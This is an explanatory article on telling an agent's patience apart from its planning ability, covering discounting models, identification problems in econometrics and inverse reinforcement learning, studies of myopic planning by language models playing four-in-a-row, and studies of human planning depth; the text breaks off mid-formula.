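# Telling Patience from Planning Ability in the Behavior of Agents

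## What are patience and planning competence, and how can they look the same?

In the study of choices over time, patience is the weight an agent gives to later payoffs that it has foreseen and understood. Planning competence is the ability to foresee what actions lead to and work out which course best serves a given objective. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person deciding how much to save, a monkey in a laboratory task, a program that learned a game by trial and error, or a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) working through a task of many steps. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists try to measure how much agents care about the future, mostly by watching what the agents choose.

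Patience and planning competence can look the same because they affect the same choices. Someone who spends a bonus at once may care little about next year, or may not have worked out how much the money would have grown by then. In 1889 the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk blamed people's neglect of the future partly on an "inadequate power to imagine and to abstract", and in 1920 Arthur Pigou blamed it on a defective "telescopic faculty". Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), who recount this history in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, distinguish the two terms in their title. Time discounting covers any reason for caring less about a future consequence, including doubt that it will arrive, while time preference is only the preference for having utility (roughly, well-being) now rather than later. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, similarly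 separate pure time preference from other sources of discounting, such as the chance of dying first and the inability to forecast accurately. Patience is a matter of time preference, whereas a failure to forecast is a matter of competence, even when it produces the same behavior as impatience.

### Putting a number on delay

The standard way to describe patience is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff's weight once for each step of delay. Write it as δ. An agent that expects a payoff r₀ now, r₁ one step later, r₂ the step after that and so on values the whole stream at the discounted sum

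V = r₀ + δ·r₁ + δ²·r₂ + δ³·r₃ + …

With δ = 0.9, 10 points three steps away are worth 10 × 0.729 = 7.29 points today. Delay does not matter when δ = 1, so the sum is a plain total, and only the present payoff counts when δ = 0. Economists often quote a discount rate instead, which is roughly 1 − δ for factors near 1, so a factor of 0.95 corresponds to a rate of about 5 percent per step. A higher rate means a lower factor and therefore more impatience. The sum adds utilities, not dollars or points, and an agent may value its tenth point less than its first. For simplicity, the examples below treat every point as equally valuable.

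This kind of discounting is called exponential because the weight on a payoff t steps away is δ raised to the power t. Paul Samuelson proposed the model in 1937. Its distinctive property is consistency over time. The agent weighs payoffs at two dates against each other based only on the gap between the dates, so it still prefers a plan made today when the time comes to carry it out.

People and animals often violate this. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the usual illustration, an agent that takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. No exponential discounter can do both, because any daily discount factor low enough to produce the first choice (below about 0.91) also favors the earlier $100 a month out. Hyperbolic discounting permits the reversal. It weights a payoff t days away by 1/(1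 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1 per day, tomorrow's $110 is worth $55 now, so the agent takes the $100. A month out, the $110 is worth 110/32, or about $3.44, and the $100 is worth 100/31, or about $3.23, so the agent plans to wait. When day 30 arrives, it takes the $100 instead. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a simpler variant, discounts exponentially but also multiplies every payoff that is not immediate by a factor β. With β = 0.7, any delay cuts a payoff's weight by 30 percent, in addition to the exponential discount.

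A hyperbolic curve in someone's choices is not enough to establish a particular time preference, because at least two other causes generate the same curve. One is the risk that an agent won't survive to collect its reward, which Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) study in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, building on a 1998 result by Sozou. If the risk per step is constant and known, the agent should discount exponentially, with δ equal to the probability of surviving another step. If the agent is unsure how large the risk is, averaging over the possibilities can give 1/(1 + kt). The other cause is poor foresight. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) derive a hyperbola from agents who have no time preference but whose forecasts get noisier the further ahead they look.

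### Horizon and lookahead depth

The word "horizon" has several meanings in this literature. Fedus and colleagues use "effective horizon" for the distance far beyond which a discount factor makes rewards negligible. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses "time horizon" for the future moment at which outcomes count toward an objective. Others use "horizon" for how far ahead a search goes. From here on, "horizon" means the number of steps the task will last, or the chance at each step that it ends.

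An agent's lookahead depth is how far ahead it looks when evaluating an action, which is separate from its horizon. An agent with a depth of two considers what it gets in this step and the next two, and nothing after that. An agent that knows it has five steps left plans over five, then over four, and may act differently as the end approaches, whereas an agent with a fixed lookahead depth always looks the same distance ahead, however much of the task remains. Kaelbling and colleagues (1996), in *Models of Optimal Behavior*, call planning with a fixed depth receding-horizon control, and they note that discounting is conceptually similar but easier to handle mathematically.

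They also give a small example of how the two can produce the same behavior. An agent stands at a fork with three paths. If it adds up rewards over the next five steps, the paths are worth 6, 0 and 0, so it takes the first. An agent that looks ahead without limit and discounts mildly values them at 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so it takes the second. But the limited planner also takes the second path if it looks 1,000 steps ahead, and the discounting agent takes the first if its discount factor is cut to 0.2. An onlooker who sees only that an agent takes the first path can't tell whether it looks five steps ahead or discounts by 80 percent a step.

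In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) separate language models that give distant consequences less weight from ones that fail to consider them at all. At the extreme, an agent that evaluates only the immediate result of its action (a lookahead depth of zero, in the counting used here) is identical in their equations to a full planner with a discount factor of 0.

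### A taste in economics, a setting in reinforcement learning

Part of the confusion arises because two fields use the same symbol for different things. In economics, the discount factor is a property of the person. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes it as a parameter that encodes an agent's willingness to trade present for future consumption and that the analyst must infer from data. The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave this interpretation a formal basis in 1960 by deriving exponential discounting from axioms about preferences, including one that earlier rewards are better than otherwise equal later ones.

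Samuelson himself was warier, calling it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize a sum of this form. His model nonetheless combined every motive earlier writers had discussed, including foresight, into one number. Frederick and colleagues attribute part of the enormous spread in later estimates of discount rates to this. If a single parameter reflects fear of death, lack of imagination and love of the present, there is little reason to expect estimates of it to agree.

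In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, the designer usually picks the discount factor (written γ), largely for practical reasons. Without discounting, a program that earns one point per step forever has an infinite total, which is useless for comparing courses of action; with a factor of 0.99, the total is 100. A factor below 1 also guarantees, in the basic theory, that repeated updates to the program's value estimates converge on a single answer. Training tends to go better too. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 thesis, notes that with neural networks, lowering the factor gives much more stable performance even when the objective includes no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes the same compromise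 in a program that learns to adjust a genetic algorithm's settings. Larger factors eased the problem of long horizons but made learning less stable, and the default of 0.99 was the most effective for learning.

Some researchers question the use of a fixed discount factor. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that nobody had shown a fixed factor to be suitable as a general model of human preferences, and derives a more flexible one from axioms of rational choice. This factor can vary with the situation and temporarily exceed 1. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, go further and recommend maximizing average reward per step, instead of discounting, for tasks that never end.

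Suppose a designer wants a program to maximize its total score but trains it with a discount factor of 0.99 because that makes training steadier. A reward 1,000 steps away then carries a weight of about 0.00004, so the program will neglect it. An economist inferring preferences from the program's behavior would see strong impatience over long delays, though the designer wanted none. Enacted discounting is a neutral term for the discount factor that best reproduces what an agent did, whatever caused its actions.

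### Four agents that take the 4 points

Suppose a game lets each player take 4 points now or 10 points three rounds later, but not both. The rounds in between give no points. Four agents play, and all of them take the 4 points.

The impatient agent understands the game perfectly and knows that the 10 points will arrive. But its discount factor is 0.6, so it values them at 10 × 0.6³ = 10 × 0.216 = 2.16, which is less than 4. Choosing the 4 points is therefore not a mistake by the agent's own standards.

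The shallow planner does not discount future points. Its lookahead depth is two, so it considers only this round and the next two, and within those rounds it compares 4 points for taking the reward now with 0 for waiting. It would have waited for the 10 points if its lookahead had reached them.

The agent with the wrong deadline does not discount either, and it can plan any number of rounds ahead. But it believes the game will end after two more rounds, before the 10 points arrive. Given that belief, taking the 4 points is the right move.

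The last agent is instructed to score as much as it can this round. This is a stated objective, meaning an explicit instruction about what to maximize and over what period. The 10 points fall outside that period, so the agent's choice isn't evidence of whether it is patient, far-sighted or well informed.

Waiting is the better choice only if 10 × δ³ is more than 4, which means a discount factor δ above about 0.74. Every factor below that reproduces the choice all four agents made, so their enacted discounting is identical. As a description of patience, this range is imprecise for the impatient agent, because it includes 0.1 as well as the agent's true factor of 0.6. It is wrong for the shallow planner and the agent with the wrong deadline, who both have a true factor of 1. Fitting a hyperbolic curve doesn't separate the agents either, because any k above 0.5 fits all four.

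Real agents can be a little impatient and a little short-sighted at once, but something very like the shallow planner does exist. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way through networks of linked facts. Some moves scored best at the moment but led somewhere poor, which they call myopic traps. When the model chose step by step, it often fell into a trap on its first move. It did so much less often when the researchers had it simulate what would follow each move. They kept the model and the scoring the same, so the improvement did not come from a change in its taste for early reward.

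A single choice cannot separate the four agents, but changing the delay, the announced length of the game or the instruction can. The distinction matters because the agents will behave differently later on. If each could look one more round ahead, the shallow planner would see the 10 points and wait. The impatient agent would still take the 4, and as its planning improved, it would get better at finding early payoffs. Gabaix and Laibson similarly predict that the apparent discounting of their patient agents with noisy forecasts should shrink with intelligence, experience and time to think, because it comes from the noise rather than from a preference.

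They cite a 2015 study by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys facing an abstract choice task on a computer acted as if they discounted rewards by 10 percent per second. The same monkeys discounted very little in a foraging task with the same timing. Anyone who had taken the 10 percent rate as the monkeys' real preference would have been badly wrong about how they behaved in the foraging task. Blanchard and Hayden concluded that the monkeys had trouble understanding how the abstract task worked.

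## Can choices alone show which of the two is at work?

Choices alone cannot separate patience from planning ability unless the observer also knows something about the agent's payoffs, beliefs or objective. This is an identification problem, meaning that even unlimited observations could not single out one value of the parameter. An observer who watched the four agents take the 4 points a million times still could not tell them apart.

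Economists have mostly studied a narrow version of the problem. They assume that the agent plans perfectly and ask whether its choices reveal its discount factor. Even under that assumption, the choices usually do not reveal it.

### Any discount factor will fit

Suppose an agent can take 4 points now or wait three rounds for a prize, and it takes the points 86 percent of the time. The observer doesn't know how much the agent values the prize. The agent may value it at 10 and have a discount factor of 0.6 per round, which makes the prize worth 2.16 now, or it may value the prize at 2.16 and not discount at all. In both cases the 4 points are worth 1.84 more than the prize, so the agent takes them equally often.

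The 86 percent follows from the usual assumption about noise in these models. Each time the agent chooses, a random shock is added to the value of each option, and the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other equals the difference in their values. A gap of 1.84 gives odds of about 6.3 to 1. Choice frequencies therefore show how much more the agent values one option than the other, but not how much of that gap comes from the present and how much from the future.

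John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, proved that any discount factor can fit the same choices in a broad class of models called dynamic discrete choice models. In these, an agent repeatedly picks from a menu, and each pick affects the situation it faces next. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) gives a version of the proof. It starts with any discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The observed odds of the agent's choices give the total difference in value between two actions. Subtracting the part the future would contribute at that discount factor leaves a remainder, which is treated as the present payoff. This always works because the present payoff can take any value. Once the payoff of one reference action is set to zero, exactly one set of payoffs fits the data for each discount factor.

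*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) reports that most applied studies respond by assuming a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99. Studies that estimate it often find lower values, which are taken as a sign that people and firms may be more impatient than economists tend to assume. People and firms may also be worse at planning, but the standard model excludes that possibility from the start.

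The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behavior. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) simulated experts who had the same reward function but different discount factors. With two experts in a toy task, for every pair of discount factors they tried, some reward function reproduced both experts' behavior. About 40 percent of those reward functions transferred badly to new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors worked. But Yao and colleagues treat a short planning horizon and a low discount factor as the same thing, so their method cannot recognize a patient expert who plans badly.

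### What narrows the discount factor down

One remedy is to find something that changes future payoffs but not present ones. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord take an example from a 2015 study of American drug insurance by Finkelstein and colleagues. Patients paid 25 percent of their drug costs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then paid the full cost up to $5,726. Patients who ignored the future would cut back only after reaching $2,510, while those who looked ahead would cut back as they approached it, even though the price they paid that day had not changed. The size of this early cutback is evidence of how much weight patients gave to later costs.

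Abbring and Daljord show that this intuition is only partly right. Setting aside values very close to 1, an exclusion restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set, which may contain more than one value. In one of their numerical examples, 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices exactly. This can happen because the agent's response depends on both the discount factor and how much its action changes the future's value, which itself depends on the discount factor. A low factor with a large change can therefore produce the same response as a high factor with a small one.

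Assumptions about the shape of payoffs can also help. Hao and colleagues studied crop choices in Story County, Iowa, and assumed only that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability. For farmers who planted corn after corn about 40 percent of the time, this assumption bounded the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848, entirely below the values that most studies assume.

The answer is cleaner when there is a known final round and payoffs stay the same over time. Choices in the final round depend only on present payoffs, because there is no future to consider. Once those payoffs are known, choices in the round before reveal the discounting. Suppose a worker can work or rest in each of two rounds. Resting always has a payoff of zero, and a worker who works in the first round is trained in the second. In the final round, untrained workers choose to work 27 percent of the time and trained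 workers 88 percent. These figures determine the payoffs, and therefore the value of being trained. In the first round, an untrained worker who ignored the future would still work 27 percent of the time, and one who gave it full weight would work 69 percent of the time. If untrained workers work 48 percent of the time, their discount factor is about 0.5.

The data need not include the final round. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a firm that decides each period whether to repair a machine. When the machine is in good condition, the firm repairs it with probability 0.2515 at the first date, 0.2719 at the second and 0.3363 at the third. Comparing two dates cancels the present payoff, because the machine's condition is the same, and leaves the discount factor multiplied by an unknown change in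 the machine's future value. Any discount factor therefore fits two dates. A third date adds a second equation, which eliminates the unknown and gives a discount factor of 0.80. If the repair probabilities had not changed over time, every discount factor would have fit.

Identification assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. In Liu and Lin's simulations of a larger problem, the typical error was still 0.055 with a million histories, even though they had designed the setup to be informative about discounting.

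Present bias makes the estimates worse. In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the weight on a payoff one step away is β × δ, so the worker's 0.5 could mean β = 1 and δ = 0.5, or β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Separating them takes at least one earlier round. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that even with enough rounds, data can determine the product precisely but not the two factors, because they enter the equations almost interchangeably. They suggest looking instead for preference reversals or for people who choose to restrict their own future options. Tsubota (2022), however, derives a single value for each factor in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*. The derivation requires payoffs that are constant over time, certain actions with equal payoffs, and an agent that correctly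 foresees its own present bias. The estimator performs well in Tsubota's simulations, where the agents meet these conditions by design.

All these methods assume that the agent understands the task and plans correctly. If the untrained worker wrongly believes that the first round is the last, the worker will work 27 percent of the time, and the calculation above will give a discount factor of 0. That number accurately describes the worker's enacted discounting, but it is not evidence of how patient the worker is.

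### A discount factor of 0 and a lookahead depth of 0

A worker who knows that another round is coming but doesn't consider it would also work 27 percent of the time. This is the exact match that Abels and colleagues describe, and it holds in every task. A full planner with discount factor δ assigns an action a in situation s the value

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × (expected value of the best course of action from the next situation)

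where r(s, a) is the immediate payoff. If δ = 0, the second term vanishes and Q(s, a) = r(s, a).

Now take an agent that doesn't discount but has a limited lookahead depth. At a depth of n, it values an action at

Qₙ(s, a) = r(s, a) + (expected value of the best next action, evaluated at depth n − 1)

At depth 0, the agent has no next action to evaluate, so Q₀(s, a) = r(s, a). Some authors call this one-step planning because the agent evaluates the result of a single step. The two agents assign the same value to every action in every situation. If their choices are equally noisy, they also make the same mistakes equally often.

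This problem is harder than the one Rust described, where an observer who knew the payoffs could work out the discount factor. Here, the two agents act alike even if the observer knows every payoff exactly and can change the payoffs, the delays and the number of rounds at will. Distinguishing them requires another kind of evidence, such as what an agent does when someone tells it the consequences of each action.

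Even a good exclusion restriction may not show whether an agent is impatient or fails to plan ahead. Abbring and Daljord note that if an agent doesn't respond to a future change that would matter at any positive discount factor, only myopic preferences can explain its behavior. This holds in their model because every agent there foresees the future correctly. Without that assumption, a lookahead depth of 0 explains the behavior just as well.

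At greater depths the match is no longer exact, because a limited lookahead ignores every payoff beyond its limit, whereas a discount factor shrinks later payoffs gradually. Changing the size and timing of payoffs can therefore help tell these agents apart. Statistical models that estimate patience and planning together rely on such differences.

### Goals and flaws in planning

The most general version of the problem does not assume that the agent plans well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all of the agent's biases, false beliefs and limits on foresight. An observer tries to infer both parts from the agent's behavior alone.

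Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behavior. An agent that takes the 4 points could want points soon and plan well, or want the highest total and plan badly. It could even want as few points as possible and be very bad at avoiding them. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can be any rule, including one that treats each environment differently.

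Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and they find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as possible. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that produces the observed behavior. Another combines a greedy planner, which has a lookahead depth of 0 and maximizes only the immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else. Under this second explanation, every agent considers only its immediate reward and always gets the maximum.

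Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of human behavior, one that people would recognize as separating goals from mistakes, is more complex than these absurd ones. This half of their argument is less secure. They call it a conjecture and support it mainly by pointing out how intricate human biases are and how long people have failed to find a simple account of them. But a sensible explanation could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior of something as complex as a person. A separate result, which doesn't depend on the conjecture, is that reversing both the agent's goal and its planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of what the agent wants, leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. Preferring simpler explanations therefore can't reliably distinguish a goal from its reverse.

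Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want or what counts as reasonable planning, and that observation alone can't supply them. People routinely make such assumptions about each other. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student misjudged the work. A model that attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

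Shah and colleagues tested how much an observer needs to assume. They simulated agents moving around a grid with rewards in some squares. Some agents planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or over- or underestimated the chance that a move would go as intended. The researchers assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks. The reversed explanation still fits under that assumption, so they added either the assumption that the agent plans almost optimally or a set of tasks whose rewards they already knew.

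They then trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planning and inferred the rewards from it. They scored the result by how much true reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards. Across all the agents, this reward averaged 86 percent of the maximum when the network started out as a near-optimal planner, 90 percent when the researchers supplied known rewards for some tasks, and about 3 percent with neither.

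So modest assumptions help a lot, though the method was far from perfect. For short-sighted agents whose choices had no noise, learning how they planned did no better than assuming that they planned optimally (81 to 83 percent in each case). Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. The monkeys that seemed impatient in an abstract task but patient while foraging are one example.

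### Separating the four agents

An experimenter who designs the game has advantages over an economist studying farmers. The experimenter knows the payoffs, at least if the agent values points at face value, and can change one feature at a time. For instance, raising the later payoff while leaving the 4 points unchanged creates an exclusion restriction by design.

In the original game, all four agents chose 4 points now over 10 points three rounds later. The table shows what each would do after a single change, assuming that an agent's preferences and way of planning stay the same from one version to the next, and that the agent told to maximize this round's score would otherwise be patient, far-sighted and well informed.

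| Change to the game | Impatient agent (discount factor 0.6) | Shallow planner (lookahead depth of two) | Agent with the wrong deadline | Agent told to maximize this round's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later payoff rises from 10 to 100 | Switches to waiting | Still takes the 4 | Still takes the 4 | Still takes the 4 |
| The 10 points arrive after two rounds | Still takes the 4 | Switches to waiting | Switches to waiting | Still takes the 4 |
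| The experimenter restates the true end of the game | Still takes the 4 | Still takes the 4 | Switches to waiting | Still takes the 4 |
| The prompt asks for the highest total score | Still takes the 4, if it keeps its own discounting | Still takes the 4 | Still takes the 4 | Switches to waiting |

The impatient agent waits for 100 points after three rounds because they are worth 100 × 0.216 = 21.6 to it now. It doesn't wait for 10 points after two rounds because they are worth 10 × 0.36 = 3.6. The shallow planner and the agent with the wrong deadline both respond to the shorter delay, since the 10 points now fall within the rounds they consider. Restating the true deadline distinguishes these two agents, because it corrects the second agent's false belief but doesn't make the shallow planner look further ahead.

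Some of these results depend on the delays and payoffs used. An agent with a discount factor of 0.7 would refuse to wait three rounds for 10 points but would wait two, so an agent that starts waiting when the delay is shortened isn't necessarily a shallow planner. An agent with a discount factor of 0.2 would turn down even 100 points, which would be worth 0.8 to it, but would wait for 1,000. For any discount factor above 0, some payoff is large enough to make the agent wait, so it makes sense to try several sizes. A very large payoff might also prompt a real agent to think further ahead than it usually does, in which case a shallow planner would look like an impatient one.

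Changing one thing at a time can also miss agents with more than one limitation. An agent with a discount factor of 0.6 and a lookahead depth of two would take the 4 points in every row of the table. It can't see 100 points three rounds away, and 10 points two rounds away are worth only 3.6 to it now. It would wait only if the experimenter made both changes at once, because it can see 100 points two rounds away and they are worth 36 to it now.

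## How does weak lookahead imitate impatience?

The shallow planner in the examples so far always looks exactly two rounds ahead. Real planners look further ahead at some times than at others, which can make them resemble an impatient agent even more closely. Suppose an agent doesn't discount, but after thinking about each round, it has only a 60 percent chance of going on to think about the next. It reaches the 10 points, three rounds away, with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Averaged over many decisions, the 10 points therefore have a weight of 0.216, the same as for the impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.6.

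The two agents still act differently. The one that sometimes stops thinking waits for the 10 points when it notices them, which is 22 percent of the time, whereas the impatient agent always takes the 4 unless its choices are noisy. But an observer who knows only that an agent takes the 4 points 78 percent of the time, and who makes the usual assumption about noise, will estimate a discount factor of about 0.65, even though the agent that sometimes stops thinking doesn't discount at all.

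Psychologists use this resemblance on purpose. Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximate planning in spatial search* that several studies of human planning apply a discount rate to later rewards to represent people who stop thinking partway. In those studies the rate measures how far people think ahead, but an economist could run the same calculation on the same choices and report the rate as a measure of people's patience.

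Tasks with no early payoff help show whether an agent is impatient or has weak lookahead. Board games are a good example, because only winning counts.

### Four-in-a-row

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against each other. Players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404.

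The models reasoned in writing before choosing a move. Only summaries of this reasoning were available for 13 models, so the researchers analyzed the other 14, which produced 9,696 reasoning traces across 1,092 games. They had GPT-5 convert each trace into a search tree, a branching record of the sequences of moves and replies the model considered. To check the results, they drew 140 of the trees by hand. GPT-5 got the maximum depth right in 98.6 percent of these and the entire tree right in 75 percent, and its errors typically involved a single move.

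Game researchers measure depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. A tree that is one ply deep contains only the player's own next move, which counts here as a lookahead depth of 0. The models' trees averaged 1.78 plies deep, and individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. In 2023, van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people look four to six plies ahead in the same game, and that better players look further. The language models that searched more also won more, but this was because they considered more candidate moves. Once Chen and colleagues took the number of candidates into account, depth made no detectable difference to the win rate.

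A model may also write about a position and then ignore it. To find out how the models used their trees, the researchers gave every position s a score h(s), based on how close each side's pieces were to the center and how many unblocked twos, threes and fours it had. They then compared three rules for turning these scores into the value V of a candidate move:

- **Myopic:** V(s) = h(s), where s is the position right after the candidate move. Everything deeper in the tree is irrelevant.
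- **Full-tree:** V(s) = h(s) where a branch of the tree ends. Everywhere else, V(s) is the best V among the next positions.
- **Discount:** V(s) = h(s) where a branch ends. Everywhere else, V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (the best V among the next positions).

"Best" means the highest value on the model's turn and the lowest on its opponent's. The discount rule is identical to the myopic rule when γ = 0 and to the full-tree rule when γ = 1.

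Suppose one move looks strong, scoring 5, but the opponent's best reply lowers the score to −3. A quieter move scores 1 both before and after the reply. The myopic rule favors the strong-looking move, and the full-tree rule favors the quieter one. The discount rule values the strong-looking move at 5 − 8γ and the quieter one at 1, so it favors the strong-looking move whenever γ is below 0.5.

The researchers fitted these rules to 13 of the 14 models, leaving out one that had produced too few usable trees. The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for every model. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the move correctly, the myopic rule did so 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was near zero for every model. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found, by contrast, that the tree-search model predicted people's moves better.

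The score came from research on human players, so it might misjudge the deeper positions and make deep search look useless. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a more generic score that counted each side's pieces in every possible line of four. This time γ was 0 for ten of the 13 models and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the others. At least one of these weights, 0.44, is too large to call "near zero", but the myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule in every case.

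The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning caused the moves. For three models, they deleted parts of that reasoning, had the model choose again, and recorded how often its move changed.

| What the researchers deleted | How often the move changed in the three models |
|---|---|
| The final decision only | 0.0 to 2.1% |
| The final decision and the whole discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
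| The final decision and the longest discussion of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The final decision and the discussion of the chosen move, except paragraphs that mention only the model's own next move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs about the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The discussion of the chosen move clearly mattered, but nearly all of its effect came from paragraphs about the move itself. Removing the deeper analysis made little difference. However, the test could miss some of that analysis's influence. A paragraph that the researchers kept could contain a verdict such as "this move looks strong", which the model might have reached by looking further ahead, and deleting the deeper analysis wouldn't remove that verdict. The fitted rules don't depend on this test, and they support the same conclusion.

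### Why the fitted weight is not a time preference

Impatience is a poor explanation of these moves, although Chen and colleagues call γ a discount factor and a value near zero would normally suggest extreme impatience. In four-in-a-row, no player gives up a later reward by taking an earlier one. An impatient player would prefer to win sooner and lose later, but it would still rather win than lose. With a discount factor of 0.6 per move, a win three moves away is worth 0.216 and a loss three moves away is worth −0.216, so the player should still avoid a move that lets its opponent win, provided it foresees the result. Impatience could matter if the player had to choose between a gamble on a quick win and a slow but certain one, but the player would need to look ahead to notice that choice.

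An agent that cared only about the present would also play very differently from these models. If it couldn't win at once, it would have no reason to prefer one square to another, because two pieces in a row are valuable only because they may become four. Yet the score that best predicted the models' moves counts such patterns, including the opponent's threats. The models that gave more weight to those threats won more often.

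The formula also differs from ordinary discounting, which counts the present payoff in full and adds later payoffs at a reduced weight. In Chen and colleagues' rule, h(s) is a quick estimate of how good a position is, not a payoff, and the value from the deeper positions is a second estimate of the same thing. The rule takes a weighted average of the two. A γ near zero therefore means that a model relies on its quick estimate and disregards what its search found. That is a weakness in planning, and γ doesn't measure how much the model would value a later win it had foreseen.

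The study covers only one game, and its detailed results come from models released no later than 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 played in the tournament, but the researchers couldn't analyze how they planned without seeing their full reasoning. The comparison with people is also rough, because Chen and colleagues read the models' search trees from their written reasoning, while van Opheusden and colleagues inferred people's search from their moves. A model might consider positions it never writes down, so part of the gap between 1.78 plies and four to six could come from the different methods.

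### How far people plan

Studies of people usually have to infer planning depth from choices. Steffen, Marković and colleagues (2023), in *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making*, designed a game for this purpose and compared 25 younger adults (average age 26) with 27 older adults (average age 69). Players fly a spaceship among six planets, some of which add fuel and some of which take it away. Each move uses either two units of fuel to fly to the next planet clockwise or five to jump to a particular planet further away, though jumps sometimes miss. Players try to collect as much fuel as possible over a round of two or three moves, so the best route may begin with a loss.

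The researchers simulated players who knew the rules perfectly and considered one, two or three moves. They then estimated which mixture of these players best matched each participant's first moves. The average planning depth was 2.1 moves for the younger adults and 1.8 for the older ones. (Considering one move counts as a lookahead depth of 0 here.) The older adults also made noisier choices and collected 38 percent of the available points, compared with 58 percent for the younger group. The difference in depth remained after the researchers accounted for working memory, processing speed and the time people took to choose.

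Impatience is unlikely to explain why the older adults neglected the third move, although an economist who saw only this neglect might conclude that they were less patient. The moves in a round came soon after one another, and participants received a single bonus of up to 10 euros based on performance, so fuel from the third move was worth as much as fuel from the first.

The analysis nonetheless assumes that time preference plays no part. Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, a follow-up with 107 adults. Their equations include a discount factor for later fuel, but they set it to 1 because it is "not simultaneously identifiable with planning depth". If some participants did care less about later fuel, the method would underestimate how far they planned. Under this assumption, the follow-up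 confirmed the age difference, with an estimated depth of 2.21 moves for younger adults and 1.55 for older ones in rounds where jumps were fairly reliable.

Sass and colleagues found two other habits that affected people's routes. Participants tended to ignore unlikely outcomes, such as a jump with a 90 percent chance of success going wrong. This shortcut is efficient because it reduces the number of possible paths over three moves from 64 to 8 and, when jumps are reliable, does not hurt performance. Participants also undervalued uncertain gains, which is discounting for risk rather than delay. Older adults did this much more than younger ones. By the fitted formula, a 90 percent chance of 100 points was worth about 75 points to a typical younger adult and 36 to an older one.

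Steffen and colleagues caution that someone with a low estimated depth may have planned further ahead than the estimate. Their simulated players know the rules perfectly, but a real participant might forget where a jump leads. Someone who plans all three moves with a faulty memory of the map can make the same choices as someone who plans two moves with a perfect memory of it. Motivation may also matter, since planning takes effort and the older adults may have cared less about a small cash bonus.

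Kryven and colleagues took the other approach and used a discount factor as their measure of how far people plan. Their participants searched mazes for a hidden exit, trying to take as few steps as possible. The model calculates the cost of searching a room first as

C = s + p × e + γ × (1 − p) × (lowest C among the rooms available next)

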